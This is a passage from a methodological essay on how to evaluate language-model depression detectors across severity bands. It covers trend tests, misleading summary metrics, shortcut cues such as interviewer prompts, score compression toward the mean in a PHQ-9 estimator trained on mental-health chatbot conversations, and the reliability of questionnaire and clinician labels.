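The Cochran–Armitage test can detect a rise even when the intervals overlap, as these three do, because it uses the order of the bands. It gives the bands the values 0, 1 and 2 and checks whether flags are more common at the higher values. The detector flagged 72% of people overall. If severity made no difference, it should have flagged about 43.2 of the 60 moderately severe cases and 28.8 of the 40 severe ones. It flagged 1.8 and 5.2 more than that, so the test statistic is 1 × 1.8 + 2 × 5.2 = 12.2.

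To judge whether 12.2 is large, the test divides it by the standard deviation it would have by chance, √(p̄(1 − p̄)(Σnx² − (Σnx)²/N)). Here p̄ is the overall share flagged, x is the value of a band, n is the number of people in that band and N is the total number of people. The standard deviation is √(0.72 × 0.28 × 122), or 4.96, which gives a ratio of 2.46. A ratio at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, so the rise is probably real.

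A trend can be significant even if sensitivity falls in the most severe band. If the same detector had flagged 50 of the moderate cases, 54 of the moderately severe and 30 of the severe, its sensitivity would rise from 50% to 90%, then fall to 75%. The ratio would be 3.9, which is even stronger evidence of a trend. Researchers should therefore also compare the top two bands separately.

Significance also doesn't show how steep the rise is. Logistic regression does, and it uses each person's exact score S. Among the depressed people only, it fits

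log(probability of a flag / probability of no flag) = a + cS

so that each extra point on the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 multiplies the odds of a flag by e^c. For the two invented detectors in the threshold model of the previous section, the odds rise by nearly 30% per point for the stronger one and about 3% for the weaker one. A squared term in S can reveal a drop at the high end. Including people below the cut-off would mix two questions, since a detector that only separated depressed from non-depressed people would then show a slope too.

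The regression can also include other things that might explain a flag, such as age, anxiety or the length of the interview. Elie and Coste did this for the smear test. Smoking and education seemed to affect the test's accuracy until the model included age, the clinical setting and whether the woman had human papillomavirus. For depression, post-traumatic stress is worth including. Among people below the depression cut-off in Lin's study, those with more trauma symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. Trauma and depression symptoms were so closely correlated (0.84) that Lin couldn't tell which the language models were rating.

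The study should also report specificity, ideally separately for people scoring 0–4 and 5–9, because a detector that flags nearly everyone will have high sensitivity in every band. If the detector also estimates scores or bands, the study should include the full table of estimated bands against true ones, so that readers can calculate recall for each band. It should also give the average signed error in each band, because underestimates in the upper bands lead to under-triage. On average, Tang and colleagues' system overestimated the scores of people in the 0–4 range by 2.4 points and underestimated those of people in the 10–19 range by 2.3 to 2.5 points.

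### What the summary measures hide

Most papers summarize performance in one or two numbers, most commonly AUC, which doesn't depend on where the scores sit on the scale. Tang and colleagues' system had an AUC of 0.89 on the E-DAIC test portion but an average sensitivity of only 0.59 at the standard cut-off of 10. The people its averaged predictions missed included three who scored between 16 and 19.

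Karlin and colleagues reported AUC at several cut-offs, which is better, but the AUC at the top cut-off has the same weakness as DeepSeek-V3's AUC for severe depression. On all of E-DAIC, a model that ranked severe cases above everyone without depression, but ordered severe and milder cases at random, would have an AUC of 0.86 at a cut-off of 20. Restricting the comparison to people with depression removes the easy pairs, which match a severe case with someone who isn't depressed.

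AUC doesn't always rise with the severity cut-off. Ishikawa and Duke took a Chinese text classifier that was close to perfect on the interviews it was developed with and ran it unchanged on 62 clinical consultations with Hamilton scores. Its AUC was 0.56 for scores of 8 or more, 0.44 for 17 or more and 0.42 for 24 or more. With so few people, the differences could be due to chance, but the classifier showed no sign of doing better on more severe depression.

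Mean absolute error mostly reflects the severity band with the most people. The audio-only version of Tang and colleagues' system had learned almost nothing and gave everyone roughly the average score, and its error was 5.4 points. The full system's error was 3.3 points overall and 4.6 for people scoring 15–19. The baseline for judging any error on this test should be 5.4 points, not the scale's 24-point range.

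Averaging the error over severity bands gives severe cases more weight, but makes the result unstable when there are few of them. In the E-DAIC test portion, each of the two severe cases would count for 10% of the average and each minimal case for about 1%. If the error for one severe case grew by five points, the band average would rise by 0.5 and the ordinary average by 0.09. Neither average shows whether the estimates were too high or too low.

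Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of bands. Each mistake is weighted by the square of its size, so a one-band mistake counts as 1, a two-band mistake as 4, and a three-band mistake as 9. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the weighted total to the total expected by chance. Near misses lower kappa much less than large errors do, which suits many purposes but not testing whether a model can find severe cases. If a model put all 275 E-DAIC participants in the right band except the ten severe ones, whom it rated as moderately severe, its kappa would be 0.99 even though it identified no severe cases.

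### False routes to a good result

A detector can also score well for reasons unrelated to how depressed people talk. The best-documented example involves Ellie, the on-screen interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, who chooses from 191 prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024, *DAIC-WOZ*) trained two kinds of model on either the participants' words alone or Ellie's alone. They measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score from 0 to 1, and averaged it across the depressed and non-depressed groups.

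| | Participant's words only | Ellie's prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer (a transformer for long texts) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Flagging people only when both graph networks agreed gave a score of 0.90, the highest reported at the time for text from these interviews. The prompts help detect depression because Ellie reacts to answers, asking people who have been diagnosed with depression follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". The Longformer model did just as well on prompts from the second half of the interview, where these questions come, but reached only 0.60 on those from the first half.

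These results come from 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in Italian interviews, where a model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. On DAIC-WOZ's separate test portion, however, they found that the graph network's score from the interviewer's prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.62, barely above the 0.59 it got from participants' words. The Longformer model did worse with prompts (0.53) than with participants' words (0.68). The shortcut exists, but some of the earlier scores probably came from choosing the settings that scored best on those same 35 interviews.

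Models not trained on these labels have less chance to learn to infer depression from the interviewer's words. Lin's zero-shot models had a median AUC of only 0.59 when given only those words. Still, if severely depressed people are more likely to have been in treatment, they will get more follow-up questions, and sensitivity could rise with severity even if the model used nothing they said. Running the detector on the interviewer's words alone is an easy check. Removing those words needn't reduce accuracy. When Tang and colleagues did so, their text model's error fell from 3.76 to 3.36 points.

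Questionnaire items left in the transcript have a similar effect, which is why Karlin and colleagues removed them. Even without a formal questionnaire, text models rely heavily on passages where people talk about symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke compared these passages with others from the same E-DAIC participants. Their text model's estimated probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher for the symptom passages, while an audio model's estimate barely changed. Direct statements about sleep or mood are legitimate evidence, but a trend measured in interviews that ask about each symptom may be much weaker in ordinary conversation, so a study should ideally test both.

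Interview length is easier to overlook. In Lin's study, people who talked more got more flags than others with the same PHQ-8 score. Tang and colleagues found that the number of utterances alone predicted PHQ-8 scores slightly better than chance. They also found that some audio and video models can detect an interview's length from the blank padding added to make every recording the same size. Those models' apparent accuracy vanished when the researchers hid the padding. A study should report how well length alone predicts depression and include length in the regression.

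Finally, a model may score well by remembering posts or people from its training data. A general model's training data may include the public posts used for testing, and perhaps their labels. This is less likely with the DAIC interviews, because researchers have to request access to them, though Ishikawa and Duke could not rule it out. A fine-tuned model may learn to recognise the speaker if the same person appears in both the training and test data. In a review that Ishikawa and Duke cite, at least six of 66 studies had this problem, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell. Splitting the data by person prevents it. For public posts, the best protection is to test on ones written after the model's training data ends.

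### What to report

Much of this protocol matches existing standards. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) lists what diagnostic accuracy studies should report, including the severity of disease among participants who have it. An extension for AI appeared in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* says the extension puts more emphasis on data sources, labelling, performance on outside data and fairness. STARD covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can still satisfy every item.

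| What to report | STARD item |
|---|---|
| The lowest reference score that counts as depression, and why | 12b |
| The model version, prompt, scoring rule and cut-off, and whether the researchers fixed them in advance | 10a, 12a |
| Whether the model could read the interviewer's words or any questionnaire answers | 13a |
| How the study counted refusals and unusable answers | 15 |
| The trend test and any subgroup comparisons, marked as planned or exploratory | 17 |
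| The planned number of people per band, with the calculation | 18 |
| The number of people in each severity band, and other diagnoses among those without depression | 21a, 21b |
| The time between the questionnaire and the interview or text | 22 |
| The full table of estimated bands against reference bands | 23 |
| Sensitivity in each band and specificity, with 95% intervals | 24 |
| The source of the texts and labels, and results from a second setting | STARD-AI |

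## Why severe depression is often rated as moderate

Most of the studies described so far include too few people with severe depression to show how a model rates them. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues at Slingshot AI report a test that included 127 severely depressed people. Their model estimated users' PHQ-9 scores from a week of conversations with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. It flagged nearly all of the 127 as depressed but scored most of them below the severe band.

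### Estimating PHQ-9 scores from conversations with Ash

The study covers 3,953 users who had filled in the PHQ-9 in the app. Most of them were unwell. Their average score was 15.95, and 81.8% scored 10 or more.

Tieleman and colleagues started from Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model released in 2026. A language model's last step normally gives a probability to each possible next word. They replaced that step with one that produces a single number, then trained the model on 3,111 users to bring that number as close as possible to each user's PHQ-9 score. They used another 420 users to choose which saved copy of the model to keep, and tested that copy on the remaining 422.

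In that test the mean absolute error was 3.98 points, and the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.67. The AUC was 0.88 at a cut-off of 10 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.89 at cut-offs from 3 to 24. Tieleman and colleagues conclude that the model "captures depression severity across the full clinical spectrum". This fits the model's ranking of people fairly well, but it fits the severity bands the model assigns them much less well.

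| | Moderate (10–14) | Moderately severe (15–19) | Severe (20–27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 120 | 127 |
| Estimate of 10 or more | 78 | 113 | 125 |
| Sensitivity at a cut-off of 10 | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| Estimate in the correct band | 46 | 54 | 51 |
| Class recall | 50% | 45% | 40% |

Of the 127 severely depressed users, 51 got an estimate in the severe band (20 or more), 74 got one in the moderate or moderately severe band, and two got one below 10. A service that used a cutoff of 10 to detect depression would have missed two of these people, but a service that reserved its fastest appointments for estimates of 20 or more would have missed 76.

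In the Cochran–Armitage test, the rise in sensitivity has a z statistic of 3.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in class recall has a z statistic of −1.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 15% of the time. The model may therefore be no worse at assigning severe cases to the right severity band than moderate ones, but these counts are not evidence that it is better.

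The model also flagged 23 of the 54 users with mild scores and 10 of the 29 with minimal ones. Adding up the counts gives an overall sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%, whereas the study reports 92% and 64%. Rounding may explain the difference. The model's estimates weren't whole numbers, so an estimate of 9.7 falls below a cut-off of 10 but rounds up into the moderate band. Six to eight such users would account for the difference. The gap is similar at a cut-off of 15, where the counts give a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 78%, and the study reports 72% and 81%.

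These figures are from November 2026. The first version of the study, from June, reported much better results, with an error of 2.62 points, a correlation of 0.80, AUCs from 0.87 to 0.92, and 70% of severe cases in the correct band. It tested the model on all 842 held-out users, without setting half of them aside for choosing which saved copy of the model to use. The developers have since lowered their claim that the model's AUC is "above 0.87 at every threshold".

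### Why estimates drift toward the average

Suppose three users write almost the same things about bad sleep, guilt and not enjoying anything, but their PHQ-9 scores are 16, 20 and 24. A model given only the text will predict roughly the same score for all three. If its training penalises the square of each error, the best prediction is 20, with a total penalty of 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. Predicting 24 would give a total of 64 + 16 + 0 = 80. The model therefore scores the user with 24 too low and the user with 16 too high.

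The same thing happens across the whole scale. People with other scores also write text typical of someone scoring 24, and in this group more of them score below 24 than above it, so the best guess for that text is lower than 24. At the bottom of the scale, more of the other scores are higher, so the guesses come out too high.

The size of the effect follows from the correlation. Let y be the true score, μ the average true score and f the model's estimate. Assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that among all the people who get an estimate of 18, for example, the average true score is 18. The remaining error, y − f, is then unrelated to f, because any pattern in it would be a way to improve the estimate. It follows that the covariance of f and y, a measure of how much they vary together, equals the variance of f:

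Cov(f, y) = Var(f) + Cov(f, y − f) = Var(f)

The slope of the straight line that best predicts the estimate from the true score is

Cov(f, y) / Var(y) = Var(f) / Var(y)

The squared correlation comes out the same:

r² = Cov(f, y)² / (Var(f) × Var(y)) = Var(f) / Var(y)

So the slope is r². If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the average estimate for people whose true score is y is

μ + r²(y − μ)

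Lee and Chen derive this bias for ordinary linear regression in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026). *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) proves that minimising squared error gives machine-learning models a similar bias.

For Ash's users, μ is 15.95 and r² is 0.67², or about 0.45. People with a true score of 24 are 8.05 points above the average, but the formula gives them an average estimate only 3.6 points above it, at about 19.6, which is just below the severe band. The next table shows how this result depends on the correlation, with μ kept at 15.95.

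| Correlation | Average estimate for a true score of 7 | Average estimate for a true score of 24 | Lowest true score with an average estimate in the severe band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.7 | 18.0 | none |
| 0.67 | 11.9 | 19.6 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 10.2 | 21.1 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 22.5 | 21 |

At a correlation of 0.67, the average estimate falls in the severe band only for people who score 25 or more. At 0.80, the correlation in the June version, the threshold is 23. This difference explains much of why 70% of severe cases were in the correct band in June and only 40% in November.

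The formula fits less well at the bottom of the scale. An average estimate of 11.9 for a true score of 7 suggests that the model would flag well over half of the mild users, but it flagged 43%. Tieleman and colleagues had added training examples with low scores, which probably reduced the share flagged.

Compression of this kind also occurs outside depression detection and language models. Age estimates from brain scans, for example, overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Mind the gap* with the extreme case of a model that can't predict age at all. Its safest prediction for everyone is an age in the middle of the group, which is too high for the young and too low for the old. Tang and colleagues' audio-only system came close to this extreme.

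If a calibrated model gives someone a 19.6, the average true score of everyone with that estimate is 19.6. Among people with the same true score, though, the estimates are wrong on average, and for severely depressed people they are too low. This doesn't matter to a nurse who has one person's estimate and wants to know how ill that person is likely to be. It does matter to a manager who wants to know what share of severely depressed people the service will see quickly.

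### Where the average lies

Whether compression leads to missed cases or false alarms depends on whether the average score is above or below the cut-off. Ash's users averaged nearly 16, so the estimates move toward a point well above the cut-off of 10. That helps explain why the model missed so few depressed people and falsely flagged 40% of the others. A model that gave everyone a score of 15.95 would flag every user, including those who weren't depressed.

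In a healthier group, the same compression makes models miss cases. If the average were 7 and the correlation still 0.67, people with a true score of 12 would get an average estimate of 9.2, and most would not be flagged. Lin's experiments on DAIC-WOZ, where only 30% of people scored 10 or more, probably contain an example. In one recalibration, Lin used 40 people with known scores to fit a straight line from each model's rating to the PHQ-8, which produces the kind of least-squares estimate the formula describes. Median sensitivity was then only 42%. When Lin instead set each cut-off to catch at least 80% of the depressed people among the 40, sensitivity among the remaining participants was 78%.

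Not every model errs by compression alone. General models that rate people from a prompt, without training on local scores, may overrate nearly everybody.

### How much of it is the questionnaire's fault

People answer the PHQ-9 somewhat inconsistently, and this random variation lowers the correlation that any model can reach. *Charting the course of depression care* (Ajele and Idemudia, 2025) pooled eight studies in which a total of 1,208 people filled in the questionnaire twice. The average test–retest reliability was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores matched perfectly.

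If that figure held for Ash's users, even a model that measured everyone's underlying severity perfectly would have a correlation of √0.82, or about 0.91, with their questionnaire scores. Its estimates for people who scored 24 would average 22.6, compared with 19.6 for the real model, according to the formula. Inconsistent answers would therefore explain about a third of the real model's 4.4-point shortfall, and the rest would come from information that is missing from the conversations or that the model fails to detect. This split is rough, because the eight studies' results varied widely and some people's depression actually changed between the two questionnaires.

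This third of the shortfall isn't necessarily a mistake about how ill the person is. Someone who scores 24 on an unusually bad day may be less ill than that score indicates, so an estimate of 22.6 could be more accurate.

### Reweighting, extra labels and averaging

Tieleman and colleagues tried several ways to improve the estimates. They were mainly concerned that few of their users had low scores, so they aimed most of these methods at the bottom of the scale.

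The first change was to weight each user's error during training in inverse proportion to the number of users in the same severity band, so that all five bands mattered equally. When training used only the 3,111 real questionnaires, a user in the rarest band counted 14.9 times as much as one in the most common band. Relying so heavily on a few people makes training noisier. By a standard measure, the weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 1,200 users, 39% of the actual number.

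Reweighting also shifts the middle of the training data, but the model's estimates are still pulled toward it. When all five bands have equal weight, the middle is a PHQ-9 score of about 12, in the moderate band. A reweighted model that learned nothing from the text would therefore give everyone about 12, whereas an ordinary one would give about 16. This helps people with few symptoms but probably makes the underestimates worse for severely depressed people. Reweighting would help severe cases in most datasets, because they are rare there, but they were the largest group among Ash's test users.

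The second method was to add more training examples. Many Ash users had never filled in a PHQ-9, so Tieleman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate their scores. They gave it the severity bands and some conversations with known scores. They told it to consider how hopeless people sounded, how well they were functioning and how persistent their symptoms were, and to "avoid compressing scores toward the middle". This instruction may spread the scores out, but it adds no information about the user. If the text fits a 16 as well as a 24, a model instructed to avoid middle scores will make larger errors when it guesses wrong.

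They then trained their own model on the real scores and Claude's estimates, used it to estimate scores for more users, and trained a new model on the enlarged set. By the end, 2,413 users had estimated scores, which brought the training set to 5,524 users and made low scores much less rare. They also reweighted the data, and the largest weight was now only 2.5 times the smallest. Rescoring the same users with the improved model brought a modest further gain.

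Training a model on its own estimates is risky because, if those scores are compressed into too narrow a range, the next model learns to reproduce the compression. But the added data also contains many more of the ways people talk about their feelings, which can improve how well the model ranks people by severity even if the added scores are imprecise.

It is hard to tell how much each step helped. In the June version, Claude's estimates cut the error from 4.44 to 4.29 points, and the model's own estimates then cut it to 2.80. In November, with all these methods available, the headline error was 3.98, so most of the drop had disappeared. Claude's estimates gave only a small gain even in June, and it is safest to assume that the later steps gave small gains too.

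The best results in both versions came from averaging the estimates of several models, four in June and two in November. Averaging improves the ranking because different models make partly different errors, which cancel out, but it can't directly undo compression. If two models each give people with a true score of 24 an average of 19.6, the average of the two is also 19.6.

### Stretching the scores afterwards

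The formula can be reversed by subtracting 15.95 from each estimate, dividing the result by 0.45 and adding 15.95 back. An estimate of 19.6 then becomes 24, and people with a true score of 24 get 24 on average.

But stretching the estimates also enlarges their errors. For a calibrated model, the average squared error after stretching is 1/r² times what it was before, so at a correlation of r = 0.67 it more than doubles. Any estimate above 20.9 would also go past 27, the highest possible score, and any estimate below 8.8 would become negative.

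Lee and Chen simulated a method that forces the slope to equal 1 during training, and the increase in error was close to what the formula predicts. In their least noisy setting, with an original slope of 0.84, the average squared error rose from 0.25 to 0.30. In one of the noisiest, with a slope of 0.34, it rose from 0.99 to 3.01. They recommend the method for studying relationships between variables, such as whether a treatment affects an outcome that researchers can only estimate. In such studies, compression makes real effects look too small, and noise in individual estimates matters less because it averages out over many people. That averaging doesn't help with a decision about one person. When a nurse sees a stretched score of 24, the patient's true score is still 19.6 on average.

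Stretching the estimates doesn't change anyone's place in the queue, because if one user's estimate is higher than another's before the stretch, it is still higher afterwards. Calling people severe when their stretched estimate reaches 20 picks out the same users as calling them severe when their original estimate reaches 17.8. A clinic that wants to catch more severe cases can use the lower cut-off on the original estimates, and it will get the same extra false alarms either way. Lin notes that recalibration in general can change how many people a model flags, but can't change whom it ranks first if higher ratings stay higher.

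Researchers also have to estimate how much to stretch the predictions. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* points out that they can't do this reliably from a single person or a small sample. They need a large group that they used neither to train nor to test the model, and even then the correction may not suit the next group. Lin calculated how much each model overrated people in one set of interviews and subtracted that amount in another set from the same laboratory. The median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had scores of 10 or more.

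A related correction can make a useless model look excellent. In brain-age research, some researchers use a person's real age to adjust the model's estimate. They fit a line that gives the typical estimate at each age, then add the difference between the real age and that typical estimate. Suppose a model has learned nothing and estimates 50 for everyone. The typical estimate is then 50 at every age, so the corrected estimate for a 70-year-old is 50 + (70 − 50) = 70, which is exactly right. De Lange and colleagues found that accuracy figures calculated after such a correction were generally high even for models that had performed poorly. A clinic couldn't correct depression estimates this way, because it would need the score it was trying to estimate. But a study could make the correction before reporting accuracy, so the uncorrected figures are the ones to look for.

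If stretching the predicted scores adds no information, the only real way to reduce compression is to raise their correlation with the reference labels, by using more informative text, a better model or more reliable labels.

### Questionnaire answers that contradict the conversation

Tieleman and colleagues suspected that some of their reference labels were wrong. A user might answer "not at all" to the question about sleep and then tell Ash about lying awake every night. To find out how common this was, they had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the conversations of 750 training users with their answers to the nine questions. They told it to look for evidence for and against the score, then decide whether the conversation supported it, contradicted it or was inconclusive. They also counted users who gave the same answer to all nine questions, a possible sign of clicking through without reading.

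| Severity band | Users checked | Contradicted by the conversation | Same answer to every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Mild | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Moderate | 178 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Moderately severe | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Severe | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| All | 750 | 10.1% | 7.1% |

The 10.1% is a little high for Ash's users as a whole, because people with low scores made up a larger share of this sample than of the user base. If the bands had the same proportions as in the test group, it would be about 8%.

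The minimal band stands out because a third of its scores conflicted with the conversation, and a quarter of its users had answered "not at all" to everything. The model flagged 10 of the 29 minimal users in the test group. These were counted as false alarms, but a few may have been depressed people who rushed through the form. The audit covered only training users, so it can't identify them.

Users in the severe band who gave the same answer to every question must have chosen "nearly every day" all nine times, for a score of 27, because no other repeated answer adds up to 20 or more. Some were no doubt that ill, but if others answered carelessly, the model would have been right to rate them lower.

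The audit is better at finding scores that are too low than scores that are too high. If a user describes sleepless nights, that contradicts a zero for sleep, but never mentioning sleep doesn't contradict a three, because people don't tell a chatbot about every symptom. This may partly explain the lower rates in the upper bands. People may also turn to Ash mainly when they feel worst, so a week of chats could make them sound more ill than they were over the two weeks that the PHQ-9 covers. Claude also saw each user's score before judging it, which may have made it more likely to agree.

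### Who ran the study and whom it covers

Everyone who wrote the study works for Slingshot and owns shares in it, and the company wants to offer this kind of monitoring. Tieleman and colleagues published their prompts and training settings, so another team with similar conversations could repeat the experiment. But outsiders can't check the original results, because the code is proprietary and the conversations are private, for good reason. The large revision between June and November makes this more concerning, although the company deserves some credit for publishing the worse figures.

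The Ash users had chosen both to talk to a mental health chatbot and to fill in the questionnaire. People who use general chatbots are much less likely to be depressed. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users recruited through the survey platform Prolific, 195 of 766 people (25%) scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. If Slingshot's model kept its sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 60% in that group, it would flag about 409 people, and only 182 of them (44%) would be depressed, compared with 91% of those it flagged among Ash's test users. The real result could well be worse, because the model has learned to move uncertain estimates toward the Ash average of 16, which is far too high for most ChatGPT users.

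The study also provides little evidence about change over time, although Tieleman and colleagues conclude that their results "support passive depression monitoring without self-report". They compared different people with one another and didn't test whether a user's estimate falls when that user gets better. A model could rank people well from lasting differences, such as writing style or mentions of a past diagnosis, while its estimates barely change when symptoms improve. Even if the estimates did fall, compression would make the improvement look smaller. If the pattern between people also held within one person, the estimate for a user whose questionnaire score fell from 24 to 12 would drop from about 19.6 to 14.2. That drop of just over 5 points is not much more than the model's average error.

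## Severity labels from questionnaires and clinicians

Slingshot trained and tested its model on PHQ-9 scores, so the study measured how well the model's output matched questionnaire scores. The reference label could instead have been a structured interview, a clinician's overall rating or the diagnosis in a medical record. These labels often differ for the same person, and no blood test or scan for depression can show which is right.

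### Self-report questionnaires

A questionnaire takes a few minutes and doesn't need a clinician, so researchers can label thousands of people at low cost. Respondents can also report things an observer can't see, such as how often they have felt hopeless. But people differ in what they count as "more than half the days", and some rush through the questions or play down their symptoms. Physical illness can also raise the score by causing fatigue and poor sleep.

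Haddad, Walters and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease*, gave the PHQ-9 to 730 heart patients in London who had no recognised depression. About 100 of them scored 10 or more, but only 28% of those met the criteria for a depressive episode in a structured interview.

The mismatch can also go the other way, when people diagnosed by a clinician score below a questionnaire's cut-off. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of ChatGPT-4o that asks the questions of a short Beck inventory in conversation. The participants, who came from a psychological service in Zhengzhou, China, also filled in the PHQ-9. Psychiatrists had diagnosed 28 of them with depression, but at most seven of the 28 scored 10 or more. Using the usual PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 as the reference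 label would have classed at least 21 of the 28 as not depressed.

Questionnaires also disagree with one another about severity. In *How Can We Use Depression Severity to Guide Treatment Selection*, Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues (2012) gave 245 outpatients with major depression in Rhode Island the PHQ-9, the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS) and the Clinically Useful Depression Outcome Scale (CUDOS). Clinicians who hadn't seen the answers rated the same patients on the Hamilton scale.

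| Scale | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDOS | 2% | 33% | 46% | 19% |
| Hamilton | 2% | 30% | 43% | 25% |
| PHQ-9, severe from 20 | 2% | 7% | 52% | 39% |
| QIDS | 1% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| PHQ-9, severe from 15 | 2% | 7% | 21% | 69% |

The last row combines the PHQ-9's top two bands, as Zimmerman and colleagues did in their main analysis. All three questionnaires had almost the same correlation with the Hamilton scale, 0.61 or 0.62, so none was clearly better at ranking patients. They differed in where their developers set the boundaries between severity bands. The PHQ-9's developers chose 5, 10, 15 and 20 because clinicians would remember them easily. The QIDS's developers matched its severe band to a Hamilton score of 18, although experts usually require 25. Zimmerman's own group developed the CUDOS and set its bands using the average scores of patients at each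 CGI-S grade and "clinical experience".

The names of the severity bands also vary. Haddad and colleagues mention an American primary care initiative that classifies PHQ-9 scores of 10–14 as mild depression, though the standard name for that band is moderate.

Changing the cutoff scores can make questionnaires agree more often on which patients are severely depressed. In a follow-up with 347 patients, Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues (2014), in *Speaking a More Consistent Language When Discussing Severe Depression*, looked for the cutoff on each questionnaire that would label about as many patients severe as the Hamilton scale did. The PHQ-9 cutoff was 22. With the new cutoffs, the average kappa between pairs of questionnaires, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.31 to 0.55 for severe depression.

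The new boundaries did less to improve agreement between the scales on individual patients. With a cut-off of 22, the PHQ-9 and the Hamilton scale each put about 23% of patients in the severe group, and they classified 77.8% of all patients the same way. These figures imply that only about half of the patients rated severe on the Hamilton scale were also rated severe on the PHQ-9.

Depression scales ask about different symptoms. Fried (2017) compared seven common scales in *The 52 symptoms of major depression* and found that 40% of the symptoms appeared on only one scale and 12% on all seven. A model trained on one scale therefore learns that scale's mix of symptoms, and may look worse when tested against another scale even if it reads the text just as well.

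### Interviews, global ratings and diagnosis codes

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks fixed questions and applies set rules to turn the answers into a diagnosis. This makes interviewers more consistent, but each interview takes staff time and still depends on what the person is willing to talk about. Haddad and colleagues used the revised Clinical Interview Schedule, which doesn't need a clinician to run it and includes rules for grading a depressive episode as mild, moderate or severe.

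People also give different answers on different days. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, pooled 46 studies that repeated such interviews with the same people and found an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders other than substance use. Reliability varies with the interview used. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression in 60 people, but that measures agreement on whether someone had ever been depressed, which is easier to answer consistently than how severe the depression is now.

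A clinician who already knows the patient can give a global rating such as the CGI-S in almost no time. The rating can reflect things the patient never mentions, such as neglected clothes. But it also depends on the patients the clinician is used to seeing, so a hospital psychiatrist might give a 4 to someone a family doctor would give a 5. When a rating is based partly on the patient's appearance, a language model may get it wrong even if it interprets the transcript perfectly, because the transcript doesn't contain that information.

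Diagnosis codes are the least expensive labels for researchers to collect, because clinicians have already entered them in millions of medical records. Billing or referral rules can influence what a clinician records, and many codes leave the severity unspecified. A code for severe depression can also stay in the record long after the person has recovered, so it may not match a later note or phone call. The absence of a code is weak evidence that a patient is not depressed, because family doctors recognise only about half of depressed patients. If a model detects depression that the doctor missed, a study that relies on codes will count it as a false positive.

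### How often clinicians agree

The DSM-5 field trials found poor agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression, so a clinician's diagnosis may not be a safer reference than a questionnaire. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013), two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. For major depression in adults, the kappa across four sites was 0.28 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35), and individual sites ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was 0.67.

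About 30% of the patients at these sites had major depression. If p is that share and κ is kappa, the chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is

p + κ(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.50

The second clinician diagnosed major depression in only about half of the cases where the first had diagnosed it, and in about 22% of the cases where the first had not.

Regier and colleagues attribute the low figure to the mixture of conditions that real patients have. One clinician might diagnose depression, an anxiety disorder, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress in the same person, while another thinks post-traumatic stress explains all the symptoms. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, added that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks (Psychiatric News, 2012). If a patient had improved between the interviews, both clinicians could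 have been right. The wording of the criteria doesn't explain the low figure, because DSM-5 kept the previous edition's criteria.

Later results suggest that clinicians agree much more when they have the same information. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Agreement across all nine cases was modest, but 88% of the doctors who read the depression case gave the expected diagnosis. That case came from a published casebook, so some doctors may have already known it. Even so, the result suggests that much of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials came from differences in what patients told each interviewer, or from overlapping conditions that a written case can leave out.

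Clinicians also agreed more when they used ICD-11. The review *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports that field trials found substantial agreement on depression. However, *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* (2025) points out that agreement was easier to reach in these trials than in the DSM-5 ones, because both clinicians attended the same interview.

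All these results concern whether someone has depression. There is less evidence on whether clinicians agree about its severity. The ICD-11 review calls the grading of severity "unsatisfactory" in both manuals and suggests adding a simple and reliable rating scale.

### Errors near a band boundary

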